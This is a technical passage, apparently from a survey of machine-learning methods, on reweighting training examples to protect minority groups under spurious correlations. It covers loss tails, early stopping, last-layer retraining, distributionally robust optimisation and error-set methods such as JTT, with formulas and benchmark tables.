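Here $w$ is the set of weights (scaled to sum to one), $M$ limits how extreme they can be, and $\gamma^*$ is the maximum margin. The distribution $p^*$ is concentrated on the examples that determine the maximum-margin boundary, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the weights are from $p^*$. Weights that favour those hard examples therefore speed up training. Because the denominator grows only with the logarithm of $t$, the difference in speed can persist for a very long time.

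Xu and colleagues also bound the test error of networks trained on a finite sample. For a network that separates its training data, the bound is smaller when the margin is larger, so weights that produce a larger margin in the available training steps can lower it. If a linear model cannot separate some of the data, the weights permanently affect how it handles that part. Their experiments used small artificial datasets and a network with five hidden units, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how much accuracy a practical system would gain.

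This reply is compatible with the vanishing effect, because it concerns a finite number of steps, while the effect appears in the limit. It is less clear how well either describes modern networks. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that very wide networks of the kind they analyse may learn differently from ordinary ones. They could not extend their result for unregularised logistic loss from linear models to wide networks, because the parameters grow until the linear approximation fails.

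*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), which concerns choosing treatments for individual patients, extends the result to a class of overparameterised networks that learn their features. Positive weights affect the path of training but leave the eventual maximum-margin problem unchanged. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) notes that such exact descriptions exist only in limited settings. Even for two-layer linear networks, nobody has rigorously shown whether gradient descent finds the best possible margin. The vanishing effect in deep networks is therefore safer to treat as a consistent experimental finding with a good explanation than as a theorem about all of them.

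### Losses with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues accept that weights fail with the usual losses but blame the shape of the loss rather than the size of the model. Logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows. They replace this tail with a polynomial, so that for margins above a threshold $\beta$ the loss is

$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{\big(m - (\beta - 1)\big)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

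For large margins this is close to $m^{-\alpha}$, and a weight now rescales the margin instead of shifting it:

$$w\,m^{-\alpha} = \left(\frac{m}{w^{1/\alpha}}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

A rescaling has as much effect at a margin of 100 as at a margin of 2. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already shown that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin boundary for a large family of losses that fall faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails. Wang and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the new limit depends on the weights. In the two-feature example, the ratio of the waterbird margin to the landbird margin approaches $(v_{\text{water}}/v_{\text{land}})^{1/(\alpha+2)}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the ratio is 0.37 without weighting and 1 with balanced weights. If the waterbirds have eight times the total weight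 of the landbirds, the ratio is 2, and the classifier ignores the background.

The exact importance ratio is often too weak for this loss. Wang and colleagues analyse two classes in a space with many more dimensions than examples, where one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other. They prove that the error is low when each rare-class example has a weight of about $\tau^3$, rather than the usual $\tau$. The exponent is 3 because, with $\alpha = 1$, an example's influence on training grows only with the cube root of its weight. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error rate of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

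They tested the loss with a ResNet-50 on a 2% sample of CelebA in which the smallest group, blond men, had 33 images. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on a test set with equal numbers of images from each group.

| Training | Weights | Cross-entropy | Polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits all examples | None | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Until the network fits all examples | Standard | 79.3 | 80.7 |
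| Until the network fits all examples | Squared | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Stopped early | Standard | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Stopped early | Squared | 85.1 | 85.9 |

Weighting made almost no difference to fully trained networks with cross-entropy, but it raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points with the polynomial-tailed loss. Early stopping helped more than changing the loss did. The results for the polynomial loss were less favourable on worst-group accuracy. After tuning, and without early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy, 53.3% for the weighted polynomial loss and 66.5% for the polynomial loss with group DRO. Cross-entropy with group downsampling reached 72.1%, although its standard error was 8.6 points. The gains from weighting the polynomial loss show that interpolation alone does not make weights useless, but on this evidence the loss is not the best remedy.

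Another approach changes the margins directly. Adding a constant to the model's score for a class or group has no effect in the limit, just like a weight, because the constant becomes negligible as scores grow. Multiplying the score does change the solution that training approaches. In the two-feature example, halving the waterbirds' scores inside the loss would make the model give them twice the landbirds' margin. The vector-scaling loss uses multiplicative adjustments, and in the CelebA test it reached 51.3% worst-group accuracy without group DRO.

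### Early stopping and strong regularisation

Early stopping restores the effect of weights by ending training while the losses are still substantial. In the two-feature example, this means stopping near the top of the table, where the weighted and unweighted boundaries are 31 degrees apart. A strong $L_2$ penalty adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. This discourages large parameters, so the margins cannot keep growing and the model cannot reduce every loss to nearly zero. The model must again accept higher loss on some examples to reduce it on others, and the weights influence that trade-off.

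Sagawa and colleagues tested both remedies in 2019. With ordinary settings, their ERM and group DRO models classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. They either raised the penalty coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA, or stopped training after a small fixed number of epochs. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with ERM first and group DRO second. It has no entry for a strong penalty on MultiNLI, where increasing the penalty gave similar or worse results.

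| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong $L_2$ penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA until one of the remedies kept the model from fitting the training data perfectly. Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO was 17 points ahead there even when both models fitted all the training data. Real networks trained for a finite time apparently don't have to reach the same solution.

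Regularisation without weighting lowered the worst group's accuracy even further. Under the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly in the Waterbirds training set, because it could no longer fit every example and stopped fitting the rare group well. Regularisation helps that group when combined with an objective that prioritises it. When both methods were stopped early, group DRO's average test accuracy was only one to three points below ERM's.

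A mild regularisation penalty is not enough to make the weights matter. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a wide network trained with weights and regularisation still reaches a squared training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, plus an error that vanishes as the width grows. In their six-digit experiment, all three methods still converged to the same parameters with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, but they separated with a coefficient of 10. The type of regularisation also matters. Byrd and Lipton found that an $L_2$ penalty restored some of the weights' effect but that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training without penalising large parameters, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also restored some of the effect, though they could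 not establish why.

The strength of the weighting now depends on the stopping time or the penalty, which have nothing to do with group proportions. A developer can calculate that waterbirds on land need a weight of 21, but no formula gives the setting at which that weight has its intended effect. Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings using worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. This selection also helps explain why reweighting often works in published comparisons despite the theory. Their best results for equal group sampling came from models stopped at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general solution, and cite two large benchmark studies in which methods for distribution shift mostly failed to beat ERM even with early stopping. Weighted mixup, which trains on blends of examples,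 is meant to prevent overfitting by changing the data instead.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer is usually a linear classifier. The layers below it turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer gives each feature a coefficient for each class. Last-layer retraining keeps the features and fits the coefficients again. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced the best-known version, deep feature reweighting, or DFR. It has four steps:

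1. Train the whole network by ERM on the original training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small set of examples with group labels, keep the same number from each group, and pass them through the frozen network to obtain their features.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the class from those features, and use it as the new last layer.

The name deep feature reweighting (DFR) can mislead, because the method changes the coefficients of features and does not need to weight examples. On Waterbirds, background features predict the class in the original training set but not in the balanced one. Training the new classifier on the balanced set therefore tends to reduce the coefficients of background features and increase those of features that describe the bird.

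The examples in step 3 should preferably be ones the network has not trained on. A network that has memorised its 56 waterbirds on land may give those photographs features that already separate them from landbirds. Refitting the last layer on them would then run into the original problem, because their losses would be near zero and leave little to correct. The network still makes errors on new photographs of waterbirds on land, and those errors show which features fail.

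Weights can still fail on held-out data. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, while a balanced subset of the Waterbirds validation set contains at most 532 images, or 133 from each group. A linear classifier with that many features can usually fit every image. If a developer kept the groups unequal and relied on weights, an unregularised classifier could drive the weighted losses to zero, as a deep network does. Balancing the data avoids this because it changes which examples are present. When there are more examples than the last layer can fit, weights retain their effect even at the end of training. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyses the best choice of weights for last-layer retraining in that case.

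The paper that introduced DFR reports that it significantly reduces the influence of spurious features and improves worst-group performance. It also cites a 2023 comparison in which DFR had the best average performance among a wide range of methods on benchmarks with unknown spurious attributes. The results of Holstege and colleagues in the previous section, which came from refitting only the last layer, give a sense of the size of the effect. In 2025, Qiao and colleagues described last-layer retraining as the state of the art for group robustness across various settings. Their own method, group-robust sample reweighting, also refits only the last layer, so calculating how each example's weight affects the result takes little computation.

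DFR relies on ordinary training having learned features that are useful for every group, even if the original last layer gave them too little influence. Qiao and colleagues cite experiments that support this assumption, and it is plausible for Waterbirds, where networks are usually pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. It is less certain for specialised medical images, or for groups whose distinguishing signs are unlike anything common in the training data. If the frozen layers have discarded the information that separates two classes within a rare group, retraining the last layer cannot recover it, and the developer has to retrain more of the network or collect more data.

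## Weighting by loss to protect every group above a minimum size

The methods so far need group labels for at least some examples. Without any labels, a developer can still compute the loss on every training example, and a group that the model handles badly will have high losses. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) without groups therefore minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting of the data within a preset limit can produce. Each example can have its own weight, whereas group DRO can only reweight whole labelled groups.

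### The worst reweighting within a limit

Let $w \ge 0$ be the weight on an example and $\ell$ its loss. The weights must average one, so that the weighted data still form a distribution. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \mathbb{E}[w\,\ell(\theta)], \qquad \mathbb{E}[w] = 1,$$

where the set $\mathcal{W}$ expresses the limit. The simplest limit caps every weight at $1/\alpha$. The worst reweighting then gives weight $1/\alpha$ to the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses and zero to the rest, so the objective is the average loss over that fraction. This quantity is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It has an equivalent form that is convenient for training in batches:

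$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta) - \eta)_+\big] \right\}, \qquad (u)_+ = \max(u, 0).$$

The best $\eta$ is the loss that separates the top fraction from the rest.

The $\chi^2$ version limits how unequal the weights are overall, by requiring $\mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2] \le r$. Its equivalent form, known as the dual, is

$$\min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta) - \eta)_+^2\big]} \right\}.$$

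Examples with losses below $\eta$ again count for nothing, but above $\eta$ the weight grows in proportion to the excess loss.

### The guarantee

Suppose group $g$ has a share $\pi_g$ of at least $\alpha$. The data are a mixture of $P_g$, with share $\pi_g$, and everything else. Reweighting the data so that only group $g$ remains therefore never requires a weight above $1/\pi_g$, which is at most $1/\alpha$. Call these weights $w^{(g)}$. They are within the CVaR limit, so the worst reweighting has a loss at least as high:

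$$L_g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[w^{(g)}\,\ell(\theta)\big] \;\le\; \max_{0 \le w \le 1/\alpha,\ \mathbb{E}[w]=1} \mathbb{E}[w\,\ell(\theta)] = \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta).$$

The proof needs no group labels or list of groups, and the groups may overlap. A developer only has to choose the minimum size $\alpha$.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gave the corresponding guarantee for the $\chi^2$ version with $r = (1/\alpha - 1)^2$. For small groups, a much tighter limit is enough. Since $w^{(g)}$ never exceeds $1/\alpha$ and averages one, its mean square is at most $1/\alpha$, so $r = 1/\alpha - 1$ is sufficient. For a 2% group, this gives $r = 49$ rather than 2,401.

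Take 10,000 training examples, of which 200 belong to a rare group, and set $\alpha$ to 2%.

| Examples | Number | Loss | Weight under CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, easy | 9,600 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Majority, hard | 200 | 2.0 | 50 for half of them, 0 for the rest |
| Rare group, hard | 100 | 3.0 | 50 |
| Rare group, easier | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.17 over all the data but 1.75 in the rare group. The CVaR is 2.5, well above the rare group's average, so the guarantee holds. The $\chi^2$ objective is 2.67 with the tighter limit. With the published limit it is 3.0, the highest loss in the dataset, because that limit is loose enough to protect any set of examples down to 0.04% of the data.

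The guarantee is about loss, and it limits the error rate only when the loss is low. Each misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, so a CVaR of 0.14 would keep the error rate of every protected group below about 20%, while a CVaR of 2.5 would not limit it at all. The CVaR also has to be low on new data, not just on examples that a large network can memorise, so this method needs early stopping or strong regularisation as much as the others do.

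### Groups that shrink when the model serves them badly

Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned with services that developers retrain on their own users' data. People who get poor predictions tend to leave, the next model has fewer examples of their group, and its predictions for them get worse. In their model, the expected number of users $\lambda_k$ from group $k$ changes from one round to the next by

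$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(L_k) + b_k,$$

where $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

One of their examples shows that groups of equal size can become unequal under ERM. Users belong to one of two groups, located at $-1$ and $+1$, and the model predicts a single number for everyone under squared loss. In each round, a fraction $e^{-L}$ of each group stays, where $L$ is the group's loss, and equally many newcomers join each group. If the groups are equal in size, the model predicts 0 and both have a loss of 1. If chance gives one group 51% of the users, the prediction moves 0.02 toward that group, whose loss falls to 0.96 while the other's rises to 1.04. Then 38.3% of the larger group and 35.3% of the smaller one stay, and the larger group's share in the next round is 51.1%. Its surplus over half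 grows by about a tenth per round while the surplus is small.

In a simulated classification task with two groups of equal size, ERM's accuracy on the shrinking group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. The $\chi^2$ version kept that accuracy at about 80%.

They also tested text autocompletion with people. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, in varying proportions, and 1,000 online workers retyped tweets with the models' help. The researchers used the workers' answers, not data from a real service, to estimate how user numbers would change over time. DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention from 70% to 85%, with slightly worse results for the majority dialect. The workers were assigned a dialect to type, so their answers may differ from those of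 people who use it.

### The bound covers arbitrary subsets

In the table above, CVaR at 2% protects every possible set of 200 examples, but only one of those sets is the rare group, so half of the weight goes to hard majority examples. Hashimoto and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a group with a low average loss has a few very high losses, and DRO focuses on a group that the model already serves well. They add that the bound is still valid, and that it is nearly exact when losses differ much more between groups than within them. That condition is hard to check for a given dataset without group labels.

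Another reply is to rule out contrived subsets. In adversarially reweighted learning, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, let a second model set the weights. This model, the adversary, computes a score $f$ between 0 and 1 from an example's features and class label, and the weight is

$$w_i = 1 + \frac{n\,f(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x_j, y_j)}.$$

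The two models take turns training, the adversary to raise the weighted loss and the main model to lower it. If the adversary scored a 2% group at 1 and everything else at 0, each member of the group would have a weight of 51 and every other example a weight of 1, giving the group just over half of the total weight. The adversary was linear in the experiments, so it could upweight a region of the data but could not single out scattered individuals.

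The next table gives the lowest AUC among groups defined by race and sex. The models were not given race or sex. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The last column shows how often a linear model correctly predicted race and sex from the other data.

| Dataset and task | ERM | $\chi^2$ DRO | Adversarial reweighting | Race / sex guessed |
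|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 90% / 84% |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 94% / 58% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 61% / 78% |

The method helped a little on two datasets. On COMPAS, where race was hard to predict, it did slightly worse than ERM, but DRO fell much further below ERM. Lahoti and colleagues also suspect that some of the dataset's class labels are wrong. They acknowledge that the method guarantees nothing for a group that can't be identified from the features or the class.

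*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) applies the same idea to deep networks. Its adversary takes the main network's last-layer features and the class label as input, and a penalty keeps the adversary simple. The worst-group accuracies below are percentages.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR | No | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
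| Bitrate-constrained DRO | No | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Class balancing | No | 85.8 | 80.4 | 67.7 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

The simple adversary closes most of the gap between CVaR and group DRO, but balancing the classes without an adversary does almost as well. Because the adversary takes the class label as input, it can learn to upweight the rarer class, and Lahoti and colleagues found that theirs did so on the Adult dataset. So it is unclear how much of the gain comes from finding hidden groups.

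### When the robust optimum is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, raised a more basic objection. Developers care about classification error, which counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For a model with overall error rate $e$, the worst reweighting puts as much weight as it can on the mistakes, so

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(\frac{e}{\alpha},\, 1\right).$$

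This depends only on $e$. Suppose model A misclassifies half of a group that makes up 2% of the data and makes no other mistakes, for an overall error rate of 1%, while model B has an error rate of 1.2% in every group. At $\alpha = 2\%$, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6, so A is better by the robust criterion, as it is by average accuracy. Any model with an overall error rate above 2% scores 1. Hu and colleagues prove the same ordering for a family of limits, including the $\chi^2$ one. A developer who selects models by robust classification error is therefore selecting them by average accuracy.

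The result largely carries over to the smooth losses used in training, such as the logistic, if the model can represent any function and the data are unlimited. If such a model predicted the less common class at some input, examples of the more common class there would have higher loss and each get at least as much weight, so the more common class would keep or increase its majority after weighting. The robust optimum therefore predicts the more common class at each input, as ordinary training does.

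This does no harm on a task like Waterbirds, where the bird determines the class and the best classifier for the training data is also right for every group. It matters when groups with the same recorded features have different outcomes, as in predicting reoffending, because the classifier then follows the majority's pattern however the examples are reweighted by loss.

For real models, which have limited data and capacity, Hu and colleagues prove the weaker result that, in binary classification, any solution robust training converges to is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. A steeper loss can still move the decision boundary a long way when the model cannot classify every example correctly. This would explain DRO's success with a linear classifier in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, and CVaR's 18-point lead over ERM on CelebA.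 However, steeper losses are more sensitive to outliers.

### Outliers in the high-loss set

Suppose the task has two classes and annotators have given the wrong class to a random 5% of the 10,000 examples. The rare group still has 200 members, counted by their true class. The model gives the true class a probability of 95% on majority examples but 20% on the rare group. The last four columns show how CVaR at 2% or 6.8% would divide the weight. The final two show the division after discarding the examples with the highest losses.

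| Examples | Number | Loss | CVaR at 2% | CVaR at 6.8% | 2%, top 5% discarded | 2%, top 7% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, right label | 9,310 | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Majority, wrong label | 490 | 3.00 | 100% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare group, right label | 190 | 1.61 | 0% | 28% | 95% | 0% |
| Rare group, wrong label | 10 | 0.22 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

At $\alpha = 2\%$, mislabelled majority examples receive all the weight, so training pushes the model to reproduce annotators' mistakes. The guarantee still holds, since the rare group's average loss of 1.54 is below the CVaR of 3.0, but it no longer helps the group. Raising $\alpha$ to 6.8% gives weight to every correctly labelled member of the group, but 72% of the weight stays on mislabelled examples.

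Discarding the highest losses first is the idea behind DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, proposed. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples, compute their losses and sort them.
2. Set aside the fraction $\epsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. Find the best $\eta$ for the CVaR or $\chi^2$ objective on the remaining examples.
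4. Take a gradient step on that objective.

The method sorts the examples again in each batch, so a discarded example can return if its loss falls. Choosing the right $\epsilon$ is critical, as the table's last two columns show. Trimming 5% removes the mislabeled examples and leaves almost all the weight on the rare group, whereas trimming 7% also discards the whole rare group. If no labels were wrong, trimming 5% would discard the rare group too.

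The theory reflects this difficulty. If the expected squared loss on clean data is at most $\sigma^2$, and the true share of outliers is $\epsilon$, then

$$\max_g L_g \le \max\left\{3\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon},\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}\right\},$$

where $\text{CVaR}_{\alpha,\epsilon}$ is the CVaR after trimming. For a 2% group with 5% outliers and $\sigma = 1$, the second term is about 34, so the bound is far too loose to be useful for a group that small.

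Zhai and colleagues first tested whether outliers caused DRO's poor results. On COMPAS, both versions of DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. After the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training examples were removed, both became stable and performed well, but flipping a fifth of the remaining labels brought both problems back. The removal probably also took out examples that were hard but correctly labeled, so the label flipping is clearer evidence that outliers were the cause.

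They then compared the methods on three datasets, with four overlapping groups for COMPAS and 16 each for CelebA and CivilComments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| $\chi^2$ DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| $\chi^2$ DRO with trimming | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

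Trimming raised every score, but some gains, such as the half-point for $\chi^2$ DRO on CelebA, are smaller than the uncertainty. $\chi^2$ DRO also cut average accuracy there from 95.0% to 83.9%, and trimming lowered it further to 82.2%. The scores also depend on group labels, because the researchers chose $\alpha$, $\epsilon$ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data.

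The chosen values of $\alpha$ weaken the link between these results and the guarantee. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8% of the data, yet trimmed CVaR did best with $\alpha$ at 25%. For a group smaller than $\alpha$, and losses that are never negative, the most one can prove about the untrimmed objective is

$$L_g \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi_g}\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha,$$

which in this case is 31 times the CVaR. The improvement on CelebA is real, but the minimum-size guarantee doesn't explain it.

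### Tying the weights together

Hu and colleagues traced both of their concerns to letting DRO weight each example separately. They proposed that the developer sort the data into categories, such as subclasses or places of collection, and give all examples in a category the same weight. They tested this with linear models on four datasets whose subclasses they knew. On all four, unrestricted DRO had a higher error than ERM under the worst mixture of subclasses, while shared weights lowered the error, for example from 52.1% to 43.0% in letter recognition. Ordinary error on the same task rose from 17.5% to 34.2%, a large loss of accuracy if the mixture never changes.

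Work from 2025 and 2026 continues in this direction because outliers remain a problem. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), on models that predict the time until an event such as death, still describes CVaR and $\chi^2$ DRO as inherently vulnerable to outliers. Cao (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, restricts the weights to mixtures of known groups. For a single artificial neuron with squared loss, the resulting algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best possible neuron under the worst mixture, even when the labels contain arbitrary errors. However, the algorithm needs samples from each group, and the guarantee covers only a single neuron, which is much simpler than a deep network.

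*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts a pretrained model for tabular data without true group labels. It estimates a group for each example, fixes those assignments, and then runs group DRO on them. In the example with 5% wrong labels, the mistakes would raise the majority's average loss only to 0.20, compared with 1.54 for the rare group, so the weight would go to the rare group. This result requires good estimates of the groups. If the algorithm put the rare group's 200 members in one estimated group with 1,800 majority examples, that group's average loss would be 0.33, and each rare-group member could receive a weight of at most 5 instead of 50.

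## Weighting the examples a first model gets wrong

DRO without group labels recalculates its weights from the current losses, so the examples it emphasises keep changing during training. Another approach is to train an identification model, used only to find the examples that need more weight, and then train the final model with those examples upweighted. Developers usually limit the identification model deliberately, for example by stopping its training early, so that it learns the spurious attribute and little else. Such a model classifies landbirds on land correctly but misclassifies waterbirds on land, so its mistakes are concentrated in the minority groups.

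This only works if the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the class. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning from Failure* by swapping which attribute the network had to predict, using a version of Colored MNIST in which colour and digit matched in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit was 50.3% accurate on balanced test images, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to name the colour was 99.97% accurate, although the correlation was just as strong. When the task was to name the digit, the loss on matching images quickly fell to zero, while the loss on the others rose at first and fell only later. When the task was to name the colour, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. A model's mistakes therefore identify the minority examples when the correlation does harm, most clearly early in training.

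### What upweighting the mistakes can achieve

The training examples that the identification model misclassifies form its error set. Precision is the fraction of the error set that belongs to the minority, and recall is the fraction of the minority that the error set contains. Let $\pi$ be the minority's share of the data, $p$ the precision and $r$ the recall, and let each example in the error set count $k$ times. The minority's share of the total weight is then

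$$s = \frac{\pi\,\big[1 + (k-1)\,r\big]}{1 + (k-1)\,\pi r/p}.$$

Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples belong to the minority, and the error set has 35% precision and 70% recall. The error set then contains 1,000 examples, 350 of them from the minority. With $k = 20$, the minority has a weight of $350 \times 20 + 150 = 7{,}150$ out of $1{,}000 \times 20 + 9{,}000 = 29{,}000$, or 24.7%. The table shows the minority's share of the total weight for other error sets and factors.

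| Precision | Recall | Size of error set | $k=5$ | $k=20$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 70% | 1,000 | 13.6% | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| 35% | 35% | 500 | 10.0% | 19.6% | 30.0% |
| 10% | 70% | 3,500 | 7.9% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 70% | 7,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

As $k$ grows, the minority's share approaches the precision but never exceeds it. A larger factor can make up for low recall, but not for low precision. In the last row, each group's share of the mistakes matches its share of the data, so no factor changes the minority's share.

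### Two networks, trained together or in turn

The methods in this section follow the same basic procedure. They differ in the signal they take from the first model, how they turn it into weights, and which parts of the final model they train with those weights.

| Method | Signal | Weight | Trained with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | Loss of a biased network relative to a second network | Between 0 and 1, updated continually | The second network |
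| Just Train Twice (JTT) | Mistakes of a network stopped early | The same factor for every mistake | A new network |
| UMIX | Fraction of epochs in which the network is wrong | Rises in a straight line with that fraction | A new network, on blended examples |
| Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) | Probability a fully trained network gives the right class | Falls exponentially with that probability | The last layer |
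| Perturbation sensitivity | Whether blurring an image changes the prediction | Balances the inferred groups | A new network |
| MARLA | As for AFR | As for AFR, without class balancing | A small correction to the last layer |
| SELF | Usually disagreement between two networks | Selects a small, class-balanced set | The last layer |

Nam and colleagues train both networks at once. They give the first a loss that exaggerates its early preferences:

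$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.7$, an example at 90% keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one at 10% keeps only 20%. The network therefore keeps learning from examples it already finds easy. The second network trains on ordinary cross-entropy with the weight

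$$w = \frac{\ell_{\text{biased}}}{\ell_{\text{biased}} + \ell_{\text{second}}}.$$

If the biased network gives a waterbird on land a 10% probability of being a waterbird and the second network gives it 50%, the weight is 0.77. If they give a landbird on land 99% and 90% probabilities of being a landbird, respectively, the weight is 0.09. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% of the training images matching, this method raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had the group labels, reached 59.7%.

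Liu and colleagues simplified the procedure by separating the two stages. JTT trains a network by ERM for $T$ epochs, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a new network on a dataset that repeats each of those examples $k$ times. For Waterbirds they chose $T = 60$ and $k = 100$. The next table shows the estimated effect of this repetition, based on their figures for how often each group appears among the misclassified examples.

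| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | about 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 22% | 48% |

Weighting lowers the share of landbirds among images with a land background from 98% to 44%, so the background predicts the class much less well. More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which follow the spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model misclassifies them because waterbirds are the rarer class. Even so, removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. By the arithmetic above, landbirds would then account for 87% of the weight on water backgrounds, reversing the original correlation.

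The particular examples matter much less. When Liu and colleagues replaced each example in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Keeping the set fixed did matter. When they recomputed it from the final model's mistakes every 50 epochs, accuracy was 88.6%, but it was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 72.1% with updates every 20. This helps explain JTT's advantage over CVaR. In the CVaR runs on Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the highest-loss examples fluctuated between 1% and 10% during training, while in JTT's error set it stayed at 19%.

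Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. On CivilComments, however, toxic comments are about 11% of the dataset, but Liu and colleagues' figures imply that they make up about 96% of the error set, so JTT does little more than balance the classes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that class balancing alone does about as well as group DRO there.

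### Choosing when to stop the first model

An identification model trained too briefly makes mistakes in every group, so its error set has low precision. If it trains for too long, it also fits the minority examples, and the error set shrinks towards nothing. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that JTT worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and did worse outside that range. They needed validation data with group labels to find that range. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that different training procedures can select different examples, because the signal depends on the model and the path of its training.

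Han, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *UMIX*, reduce the dependence on a single epoch by averaging. They train a model by ERM, record its predictions after every epoch, and calculate how often it is wrong about each example over a window of $T$ epochs:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(t)} \ne y_i\big], \qquad w_i = \eta u_i + c.$$

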